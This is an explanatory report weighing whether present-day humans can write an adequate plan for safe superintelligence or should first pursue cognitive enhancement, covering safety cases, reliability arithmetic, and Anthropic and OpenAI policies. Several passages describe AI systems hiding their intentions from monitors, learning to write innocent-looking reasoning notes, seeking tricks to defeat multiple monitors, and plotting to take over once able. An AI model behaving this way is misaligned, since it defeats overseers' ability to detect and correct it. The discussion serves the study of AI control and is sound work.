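# Whether Humans Can Write an Adequate Plan for AI Safety or Should First Become More Intelligent

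## The question and the four courses of action it compares

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match or surpass people at intellectual work, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this safely. Most of them assume that humans with today's abilities will do the planning, and debate whether they will find a good method in time. A smaller group of writers holds that humans at their present level of intelligence cannot write an adequate plan for creating minds more capable than their own, but that more intelligent humans might (the *not-yet claim*). A stronger claim is that, however intelligent humans become, it may always be better for them to keep improving themselves than to carry out such a plan (the *perhaps-never claim*).

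*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such work. *Alignment* means shaping a mind's aims and conduct so that its power is good for the people it affects. *Cognitive enhancement* means raising human intellectual ability by biological, technical or educational means, from better schooling to gene editing and brain implants. Some authors prefer the name human intelligence amplification (HIA). A *plan* is a worked-out course of action for creating superintelligence safely, devised by the people who would carry it out. It is *adequate* if it is reliable enough, and those people have good enough grounds for thinking so, for carrying it out to be better than the alternatives.

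### Why such a plan is unlike an engineering plan

Engineers seldom get a new kind of machine right at the first attempt. They build it, watch it fail and correct the design, and a modern plan for a bridge or a reactor draws on a long record of collapses and accidents. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), thinks the makers of AGI will have no such record. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) (X-risk is existential risk, here the risk that AI kills everyone), he calls AGI a one-shot problem. A badly made system would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake, so its makers have to rely on theory and foresight instead of trial and error. He adds that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, piling up nuclear material until it melts down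 is far easier than drawing usable power from it.

The one-shot premise is a strong assumption. Developers do learn from weaker systems, which fail without killing anybody, and much of the disagreement is over how far those lessons apply to a system more capable than its makers. One reason for doubt comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they liked. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* grants that this works fairly well on current models, but argues that it will probably fail on superhuman ones because people cannot reliably supervise them. Such supervision is difficult because nobody has a way to measure whether reasoning they cannot follow is sound.

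AI may also take over the work of designing AI. That work is intellectual, so a system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work will surpass them at building its successors. The plan then has to work for systems that its writers neither designed nor tested.

### The four courses

A society that wants what very capable minds could give it has four broad options.

| Course | Who works out the plan | Needs a long halt | Intended end |
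|---|---|---|---|
| Building now | Present-day humans | No | Superintelligence |
| Enhancing first | Enhanced humans | Yes | Superintelligence, if they find an adequate plan |
| Enhancing indefinitely | Nobody, unless people later decide otherwise | Yes | Ever more capable humans |
| Delegation | AI systems, with humans checking | Not necessarily | Superintelligence |

A *halt* is an enforced stop to the development of AI more capable than humans. Both enhancement courses depend on one, since a child with edited genes takes some two decades to grow up and AI systems improve much faster than that. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of enhancing first, assumes in his proposal that somebody has already delayed AGI for a time, though not securely. Benson-Tilsen's own case relies less on a delay. He argues, for example, that a society with millions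 of geniuses already working on cancer and ageing would have less reason to gamble on AGI. A person can also favour a halt without any interest in changing brains. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other technology instead.

Enhancing first and delegation are both *meta-plans*, plans to have someone or something else write the plan. The alignment writer Kaarel Hänni finds it remarkable that most proposed alignment schemes come down to "make a guy that solves alignment for you". That description also fits enhancing first, where the "guy" is a more intelligent human. Enhanced people would start with human motives, whereas an AI system's motives are in question from the start. The worry about enhanced people is *value drift*, a change in what someone cares about as their abilities grow.

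Enhancing first aims for more than a small rise in average ability. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey by Benson-Tilsen, opens with the question of how to make many humans who are very good at solving difficult problems. Delegation starts with existing tools. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes what its author took to be the leading laboratories' best guess, which was to push human feedback as far as it will go and then use smarter AI systems to strengthen human supervision of AI.

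Enhancing indefinitely is the least familiar of the four courses. In a note on safe self-improvement, Kaarel Hänni advises a mind that wants to become more capable to change or add small parts one at a time, so that each new version keeps most of the last one's structure. He calls making a new mind from scratch an extremely frightening alternative. This course can still include AI, and Hänni expects most good futures to contain many kinds of AI components that people use as parts of their own thinking.

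This course can correctly be labeled "never build superintelligence" if superintelligence means an AI system. Hänni has objected that the label is unnatural, because the humans he has in mind would increasingly be products of deliberate design and would eventually be far more capable than anything anyone might create before 2100. On his picture, people would still gain great intelligence without building a separate machine, but more slowly.

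### One proposal, four responses

Suppose that in 2027 a laboratory brings a government a proposal for building superintelligence. The proposal runs to several hundred pages and covers how to train the system, which tests it must pass, who may switch it off, and why the laboratory expects it to stay safe.

If a government builds now, it asks the best scientists it can find to review the proposal, sends it back for revision until they are satisfied, and then funds it. This approach depends entirely on the reviewers' judgement of a kind of system that none of them has seen.

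A government that chooses to enhance humans first rejects the proposal, whatever the reviewers think of it. It negotiates a halt with other states, funds enhancement research, and archives the proposal. Perhaps thirty years later, a commission of much more capable people reads the proposal, probably finds it naive, and writes a new plan. If the commission has good grounds for calling its own plan adequate, the government builds the AI.

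A government that intends to keep enhancing people indefinitely does exactly the same things for the same thirty years. The difference appears when the commission meets. This commission asks whether superintelligence would bring anything that people could not get by enhancing themselves once more, and it is not required to produce a plan. It may well decide against building superintelligence, and so may every commission after it.

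Under delegation, the government gives the proposal to the most capable AI systems it is willing to trust, asks them to look for faults and do the missing research, and has human experts check the result. This could take months rather than decades. The experts no longer have to invent a safe design, but they must be able to recognise one and detect any errors the AI systems have left in it, whether accidental or deliberate.

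In practice, governments would blur the distinctions between these courses. Reviewers in 2027 would routinely use AI assistants, and building now becomes delegation when humans can no longer check the assistants' reasoning. Governments can put off choosing between the two enhancement courses, since both call for the same policy for a generation. But they would have to choose between enhancement and the other two courses before anyone builds the AI that a halt is meant to prevent, because a halt would be useless after that.

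### Where the idea came from

The early literature leaned towards building intelligent machines. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a mid-1960s paper by the statistician Irving John Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which is close to the opposite of the not-yet claim. The abstract treats the human brain as something to understand better in order to design the machine. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This is a simple form of delegation, in which the machine supplies the plan for its own supervision.

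In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His possible routes included computer interfaces so intimate that users might reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the natural human intellect. He devoted a section to "intelligence amplification", where he remarked that people who talk about superhuman minds usually picture an AI project. Vinge did not offer amplification as a way to gain time. He thought human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable and that people could only influence the conditions under which it began.

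In a September 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, one contributor dismissed intelligence enhancement as a "Slow Horizon" with a relatively long take-off (*Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*). If nothing restrains AI, a plan that waits for enhancement has little chance of working, so present-day versions also call for a halt to AI development.

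Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed biological enhancement as one of several paths to minds beyond the present human level, along with AI and whole brain emulation. Bostrom had earlier helped devise the "reversal test" for arguments about enhancement, which Benson-Tilsen applies to the risk from AI in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Benson-Tilsen argues that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, and he thinks it implausible that today's level of intelligence is the best possible. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably lower the risk, but admits that this is not proof. His first claim is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to reach AGI.

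Yudkowsky brought enhancement to the centre of the discussion of AI risk. He had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and spent many years on the technical problem of alignment, but by 2023 he was presenting smarter humans as the main hope. Benson-Tilsen cites Yudkowsky's view that very intelligent people might solve alignment, linking to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky from late April of that year.

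### Who holds which claim

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares hold a strong form of the not-yet claim. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, but should pursue enhancement, for instance by uploading (running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Benson-Tilsen agrees because he thinks the necessary ideas are missing and finding them takes brainpower. In his view, nobody knows how to make an aligned AGI, or how to persuade nearly everyone to refrain from making one for a century. He openly relies partly on Yudkowsky's judgement, which is the first reason he gives for thinking enhancement reduces the risk. The agreement of these three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

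In March 2025, Hänni argued that there may never be a right time to create a system smarter than humanity and separate from it. He belongs to the same small circle, and thanks Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Yudkowsky among the people whose ideas he used. He is nearly certain that creating such a system any time soon would be a disaster, but he calls it only plausible that the right time will never come, and he wants people to remain free to reconsider the question together later. He thinks it would probably be fine to create people genetically modified to be somewhat cleverer than anyone now living, and perhaps also some kinds of upload.

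The two claims are compatible because both are hedged. Enhanced humans *might* write an adequate plan, and there *may* be no level of intelligence at which carrying one out is the better choice. But different evidence would count against each claim. If present-day researchers could produce a design and show on good grounds that it was safe, the not-yet claim would lose its main support. The perhaps-never claim could still be true, because a safe plan is adequate only if carrying it out is also better than another round of human self-improvement.

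## What would make a plan for AI safety adequate

An adequate plan has to pass four tests. It has to work (*success*), and its authors need good grounds for believing that it will (*grounds*). It has to specify what to do when a step fails (*recovery*), and its intended outcome has to be worth having (*aim*). How strict each test should be depends on the alternatives, since a society that can safely wait has less reason to accept a doubtful plan than one that cannot.

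### One plan against the four tests

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a superintelligence in a sealed computing centre. The system writes out its reasoning as it works, and a weaker AI reads that reasoning for signs of deception. If six months pass without an alarm, the laboratory releases the system.

The plan's success depends on facts that the laboratory may not know, chiefly whether the notes reveal what the system intends to do. The laboratory can argue that they do by citing earlier models whose notes revealed deception. The six quiet months are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that hides its intentions well would produce them just as an honest one would.

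To pass the recovery test, a plan must specify what the laboratory will do if an alarm sounds in the fourth month. If the laboratory only retrains the system until the alarms stop, it may teach the system to write more innocent-looking notes. To reduce this risk, OpenAI recommends withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A better plan would name the person who shuts the system down and set the conditions for starting it again.

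The plan also fails the test of aim, because the laboratory has not decided what the released system is for. A system that faithfully obeyed the company's chief executive could pass the other tests and still leave everyone else under one person's rule.

### Why good grounds are a separate test

A plan's success doesn't show that people had good grounds for following it, because those grounds depend on what they could find out beforehand. A man who walks across a frozen lake without measuring the ice may reach the other side, but he has no way of knowing that he will. If he first drills test holes along the whole route, he can have good grounds for crossing and still fall through a thin patch between two holes.

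The decision to build has to rest on reasons to expect the plan to work, because nobody can observe whether it succeeds until afterwards. Somebody may already have written a plan that would work, but if reviewers cannot tell it from a dozen plausible plans that would fail, its existence gives them no reason to go ahead. The claim that humans cannot yet write an adequate plan can therefore be true even if people today can come up with the right design.

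Good grounds need not amount to proof. In other dangerous industries, companies write a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most capable systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train. Researchers at Anthropic who sketched some safety cases for AI in 2024 thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. They asked instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

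### The arithmetic of many steps

If a plan has twenty necessary steps, and each has a 95% chance of working whatever happens to the others, the chance that all twenty work is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of working (the twentieth root of 0.9).

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all twenty work |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
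| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. If a single hidden weakness would make all the steps fail together, the whole plan is as reliable as one step, 95%. If no two steps ever fail together, the twenty 5% chances of failure add up to certain failure. The 36% therefore illustrates how fast small doubts accumulate and is not an estimate for any real plan.

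Backups help more than anything else. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before he resigned in 2026, wants AI laboratories to have the kind of redundancy found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. If every one of the twenty steps has an independent backup that is also 95% reliable, a step fails only when both parts fail, which happens once in 400 cases. The plan's overall chance of success then rises from 36% to 95%. If one in five failures of a main safeguard also disables its backup, however, the overall chance is only 79%. A deceptive AI could make these shared failures much more common, because a system trying to get past two monitors has a strong reason to look for a trick that defeats both.

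All these figures take for granted that the reasoning behind them is correct. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable*, which deals with disasters such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, that a risk estimate also has to allow for a flaw in the argument that produced it. The overall chance of success is

P(success) = P(success if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(success if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

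A safety case might put a plan's chance of success at 99%, but have a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw in its reasoning. If the plan would still succeed half the time despite such a flaw, its overall chance of success is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 94%. The risk of failure is then nearly six times the 1% stated in the safety case. More work within the same argument would hardly help, since raising the 99% figure to 99.99% would lift the overall chance only to 95%. If outside critics could instead bring the chance of a serious flaw down from 10% to 2%, the overall chance would rise to 98%.

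The likelihood of a flaw is hard to estimate. The 10% figure is a guess, because there is no record of past failures to check such arguments against.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine which result would be good enough. A 6% chance of killing everyone is far more than any regulator would accept from a power station. Someone might still accept it if they were certain that a careless rival would otherwise build the same system with a 50% chance of disaster, but accepting it would be reckless for someone who thought development could be halted.

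### Instructing a mind whose options we cannot imagine

The aim test assumes that people can say what they want from a superintelligence. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, even assuming that people could build one that obeys them. He worries that a superintelligence would probably have options no human could have imagined, and that human concepts would fit these options badly. Since people have to phrase their instructions in human concepts, the instructions would give little guidance about the choices that mattered most.

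Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans cannot conceive of, so Conitzer uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve ants' interests, as ants understand them, and he writes short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

In one version of Conitzer's thought experiment, the humans do only what ants can understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. When a disease destroys the colonies, the humans don't know what to do because they never learned any science. In another version, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this and cannot understand it when it happens. In a third, the humans may only pass on information, and they find it impossible to explain infection to an ant. In a fourth, the humans may act only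 in ways an ant would recognise, so they lead sick ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal. Conitzer also imagines humans who may do anything except alter the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is.

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand, much as proposals for *extrapolated volition* would have an AI do for people. Conitzer is not sure the question is meaningful, because the ants would have to be different from what they are to understand the options.

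Some outcomes in the memoirs are much worse than others. Conitzer thinks the ants would consider the anteater farms worse than having no humans at all, but in most of the other versions the humans just do much less good than they could have. He accepts that people might settle for a limited outcome like that, as long as they acknowledge the limits. His argument is therefore stronger against plans that promise everything a superintelligence could offer than against a plan to ask for a few things people already understand, such as a cure for a particular disease.

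Whether a plan is adequate also depends on how far a superintelligence's understanding would exceed that of humans. Humans have language and science, and with enough help they might be able to understand anything important that a superintelligence found. Conitzer sees no basis for confidence in this, and mentions that a century of quantum physics has brought little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. That example is weaker than he suggests, because physicists use quantum theory with great precision without having an intuitive picture of it. People might learn to judge an AI's proposals in the same way.

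If there are moral facts, a superintelligence may be better than people at finding them, but its makers might not be satisfied even if it discovered the right aims. Conitzer asks whether humans would accept the answer if it were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well could require resolving all the problems of philosophy. People may still find reasonably good solutions with help from AI that is not yet superhuman, or over a long period of reflection, so he does not conclude that they should give up.

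Conitzer assumes throughout that human brains stay roughly as they are. Cognitive enhancement would make that assumption false, and a person with a wider range of concepts could give better instructions. How much better depends on how much of the gap enhancement closes.

### Plans and meta-plans

One way to tell a plan from a meta-plan is to ask what a competent stranger could start doing with it. She could start building the superintelligence from a plan, but from a meta-plan she could only start recruiting, educating or training whoever will design the superintelligence.

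A meta-plan has to pass the same tests, but it needs a different kind of evidence. There is no design to inspect yet, so the people who adopt it need reasons to trust the future author's ability and motives, and a way to recognise good work when they receive it. A meta-plan can also go unnoticed inside a long plan. If nineteen steps describe engineering and the twentieth is to have AI systems solve whatever problems remain, that last step needs the same 99.5% reliability as the others and may be much harder to assess.

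Handing the work to an AI or to enhanced humans does not necessarily remove the original difficulty either. Conitzer thinks an AI that could help align a superintelligence without being one would probably know as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence, though its help might still be useful. The same doubt applies to enhanced humans, who would be more capable than the people who chose them but still far less capable than the system they had to plan for.

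### What the developers have written

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for deciding whether to continue development, not designs for a safe superintelligence. The rules are closer to what this report calls meta-plans, because they describe how the companies will judge arguments their staff have not yet written.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic lists capabilities that would call for stronger protection, such as the ability to replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. For each capability, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which measurements will show that a system has crossed a capability threshold, or which protections will be enough.

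Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research. It also says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if others do not, because the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, judges on balance in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. Both points seem right, because the new version is a better guide to what Anthropic will do but constrains the company less.

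The policy does better at requiring grounds for Anthropic's decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that gives its evidence and reasoning and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind these assessments, in which case analysts should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. But the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether an assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, a power Anthropic gave the trust in April 2026.

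Anthropic's commitment to delay development depends on its competition. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will wait as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety. In situations its commitments do not cover, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 after a series of incidents with its own AI agents, covers reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

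OpenAI's guidelines are most specific about recovery. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for a Chinese financial news site, that a training run would stop automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a priority alarm in time. If anyone found a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI would start a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run. To strengthen the safety case, someone from another team would write a dissenting report looking for holes in it. The chief scientist, the head of safety and a research leader would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, does not know whether this would be enough, but thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice.

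OpenAI has since invited outsiders to look for faults, signing agreements with four independent assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the work of one of them, Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are far from independent, because a clean record in tests and internal use means much less if the monitors would miss that reasoning. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

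The September guidelines do not cover what happens after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also describes protections for internal use and public release. Neither document addresses what a superintelligence should be for. OpenAI came closer to that question on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI reasons, much as Conitzer does, that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. OpenAI does not specify how human capabilities would grow, but on this principle cognitive enhancement would allow more capable AI.

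OpenAI's proposal describes what to avoid but gives few details. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

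### Whether a plan for the next step is enough

A defender of the developers could reply that no large project passes these tests before it begins. When President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, NASA had not decided how its astronauts would get there. It chose the route later, tested the parts one by one, and lost three astronauts in a fire on the launch pad before it succeeded. On this view, a developer needs a plan only for its next model, and can use what it learns to write a better plan for the model after that.

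This reply is fairly persuasive. A plan for one short step can fail in fewer ways than a twenty-step programme. It also rests on better evidence, since the next model will usually resemble the last one more closely than it resembles a superintelligence. A detailed design for a system many generations away would probably be wrong, so it is reasonable for Anthropic not to pretend to have one.

However, small risks at each step can add up to a large one. If each of twenty successive models has an independent 99% chance of causing no catastrophe, the chance of getting through all twenty without one is 82%. According to The News International, Robinson thinks that fixing problems as they appear is bound to fail once AI systems act autonomously. After losing a crew, NASA could stop flying and redesign the spacecraft, but a developer that has lost control of its system may not be able to stop and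 fix it.

A plan that covers only the next step is adequate only if people would still be able to stop after a failure, and if they can tell in advance which step would take that ability away. Anthropic tries to mark such a point with its threshold for automated research, since it expects other dangers to develop very quickly beyond it. It is uncertain whether a developer could recognise the point in time, or would stop there with rivals close behind.

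## The case that present-day humans cannot write such a plan

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen have argued for the not-yet claim in several places. Together, their reasons form an argument with five premises.

1. Nobody gets to repeat a failed attempt at superintelligence. This is Benson-Tilsen's one-shot premise, and MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, warns that people will have to solve many problems "on the first critical try".
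2. Tests on weaker systems do not settle how a much stronger one will behave. MIRI argues that many alignment problems do not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous.
3. Success therefore depends on theoretical understanding that people have before they build the system. Benson-Tilsen draws this conclusion in *HIA and X-risk part 1*.
4. Gaining that understanding takes more ability than building the system does. Benson-Tilsen thinks the level of ability at which someone can start making real progress on alignment is well above the level at which they can start making real progress towards AGI.
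5. The ablest people who have tried are still far from it. MIRI's researchers have studied the problem for two decades, and they think the field is nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence a lasting concern for worthwhile goals.

If all five premises hold, present-day humans who built a superintelligence would probably fail to align it. They also could not write an adequate plan, because they would have no good grounds for trusting it. It does not follow that alignment is too hard for the human brain as such. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does not claim that any of the difficulties he discusses would be beyond ordinary human science given a century and unlimited retries. Benson-Tilsen also limits his claim in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* to the time available, which he takes to be some decades. He expects the philosophical problems to be beyond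 today's population in that time.

Scientists usually solve hard problems through many failed attempts, so the case for making humans smarter first depends heavily on the premises that rule out learning from failure. Halting AI development could give researchers a century to work on the problem, but it would not let them try again after a failure.

### How much safe failures can teach

MIRI compares testing an AI with deciding whether to give someone a great deal of power. Watching a candidate play a board game, when they know they are being watched, reveals nothing about whether they would abuse real power. Likewise, an AI with no chance of taking over may behave well even if it would take over given the chance. Even fairly unintelligent people can usually hide their intentions until they have an opportunity to act.

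In the discussion beneath MIRI's essay, one participant compared testing a superintelligence with testing cars and satellites. A crash test is good evidence because the cars on the road are near copies of the car tested. Satellites are harder to test because no laboratory reproduces years in orbit, but many still work the first time. A superintelligence would be like a satellite launched with software its engineers could not test, because they could only try a separate test version.

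Critics reply that AI improves gradually, which gives developers time to find and correct problems. Yudkowsky answered this in the same discussion by imagining a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. However long the keepers work with the dragon while it is small, their lessons have to carry over on the first try once the army can no longer stop it. That remains true if the dragon takes ten years to mature instead of a day, or if the city raises a hundred dragons.

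Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that nobody can remove all the risk, but objected that Yudkowsky had not shown that the lessons would *probably* fail to carry over. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Shlegeris thinks the important question is how capable AI systems are when they start plotting against people, compared with how capable they must be to succeed. If they start early, researchers can catch clumsy systems plotting, try remedies and see which work. If they start late, people can use highly capable systems that are not yet plotting to work on the problem. The critical attempt comes without useful warning only if the two levels of capability are close together. Shlegeris called these arguments plausible but not very robust.

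Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical case in which 24 things change between the AI systems people can safely get wrong and the first one they cannot. Twelve changes appear early, researchers imagine and look for another six, and the last six surprise everyone. If a third of the researchers' solutions then fail, he thinks everyone dies. Another participant thought two thirds working should be plenty, provided that the solutions back each other up. For instance, if any one of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, a hostile AI has to fool them all. As with the reliability arithmetic for a plan of many steps, the result depends on whether each safeguard has an independent backup. Shlegeris also doubted that so many things would change together, because machine learning does not usually advance in such jumps.

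Yudkowsky is right that some step will go beyond anything people have tested. More optimistic researchers also accept this, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counts the first critical try among the core difficulties of alignment. But people could still learn from earlier failures. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that some step will be untested with the claim that earlier failures teach nothing. The first claim is better supported than the second, which depends on facts about future systems that nobody has yet observed.

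Gradual progress also helps only if developers use the time well. Shlegeris's hopeful case assumes that thoughtful researchers increase capabilities slowly and test their remedies at each stage, but he expects real companies to be far more reckless. One of MIRI's critics in the discussion put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. That hardly supports going ahead, even though it is much lower than the chance of over 90% that MIRI's leaders would give for extinction if governments do not intervene.

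### What people would have to understand in advance

Developers design the procedure that trains a modern AI system, not the system's inner workings. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well at its training tasks. MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal, from *inner alignment*, getting any chosen goal into the system. It regards inner alignment as the more fundamental problem and uses evolution as an example. Evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, but they acquired a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was once a good guide to nutrition, and later invented junk food. A theory of alignment would have to predict which goals a training procedure instils and what the system will do with them in situations that never came up in training.

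Benson-Tilsen argues that a highly capable mind will keep making discoveries, and that some of them will change its most basic concepts, including those its makers used to express its goal. A system that protects humans, for example, might come to think that some artificial minds count as human. For a goal to last, something in the mind has to preserve it through these changes. He thinks researchers do not know what that would be and that the field has never understood the difficulty. One critic replies that people could stay in charge of how the system updates its goals, so the goals would not have to be stable by themselves. Another found the argument too unclear to analyse. Even if Benson-Tilsen is right that researchers lack this knowledge, it does not follow that humans cannot acquire it.

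Engineers have often built working machines without a theory to explain them. Steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, but many boilers exploded in that time. A problem that allows only one attempt leaves less room for trial and error, but a few scientists have worked out correct theories from very little evidence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Einstein, who developed general relativity from faint hints long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground.

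MIRI points out that people could test a theory of alignment only once under the conditions that matter. Enhanced humans would also get only one attempt, so their greater intelligence would have to make them much better at knowing beforehand whether they were right.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but that humans are not yet intelligent enough for their belief that they have a solution to be good evidence that they do. Alchemists could not tell the feeling that they were about to make gold from knowing how to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might notice when they were rationalising and might stop expecting a clever idea to work when it would not.

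Sufficiently reliable judgement would give an adequate plan the good grounds it needs, but it is not clear that intelligence produces such judgement. Einstein spent about three decades looking for a unified theory of physics and never found one. Benson-Tilsen admits that even very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He thinks this is harder to do when a danger is vivid, and that more intelligent people see abstract dangers more vividly. This may well apply to the general danger of AI, but it is less convincing for a hidden flaw in a researcher's own theory, which is the kind of mistake that would matter most.

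### Whether alignment takes more ability than building AI

Benson-Tilsen places the threshold for alignment so high mainly because alignment researchers get much worse feedback than capabilities researchers do. A developer who changes a training method can measure whether the system does better at its tasks, but it is much harder to tell whether the system would keep pursuing the same goal after becoming far more intelligent. He also thinks extra resources speed up work on capabilities but have so far done little or nothing to speed up work on alignment.

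He also has a personal reason, which is that he considers himself very intelligent but not intelligent enough even to get properly started on the problem. He thinks the more intelligent people he has worked with are failing too. He does not attribute this to intelligence alone, because working through wrong preconceptions and bad ideas apparently takes years of concentration. He does not expect his experience to persuade others much, and it shouldn't, since people who had chosen an unpromising approach would have the same experience.

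In an online exchange with Benson-Tilsen, another writer agreed that alignment probably has the higher threshold, but pointed out that the ability an individual needs is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a society. Newton, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, probably needed more ability than the people who helped invent decent steam engines or rockets. But the engines and rockets took many more hours of work, and probably more frustration and personal risk. Benson-Tilsen accepted the distinction and guessed that alignment is hard in both ways.

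If alignment mostly requires a few rare insights, a handful of extraordinary people could achieve more than thousands of excellent ones. But if it mostly requires labour, a society could make progress with more researchers, money and time, without changing anyone's biology.

The argument from feedback makes it likely that alignment is harder than building AGI, but people alive today might still be capable of both. To rule that out, Benson-Tilsen would need to know roughly how much cognitive ability alignment requires. In his *Overview*, he aims for many people seven standard deviations above average, a level he estimates one person in a trillion would reach. Far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Nobody knows what a solution to alignment would look like, so nobody can derive this target from the problem itself, and it could be too high or too low.

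### Whether humanity has really tried

Past failure is weak evidence that humans cannot write such a plan if few people have seriously tried, and MIRI itself says that industry has made only a minimal effort. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and admitted that it had no solution. It disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations. Jan Leike, the team's former leader, said that the company had severely under-resourced it. The episode reflects OpenAI's priorities and is very weak evidence about what well-supported researchers could achieve.

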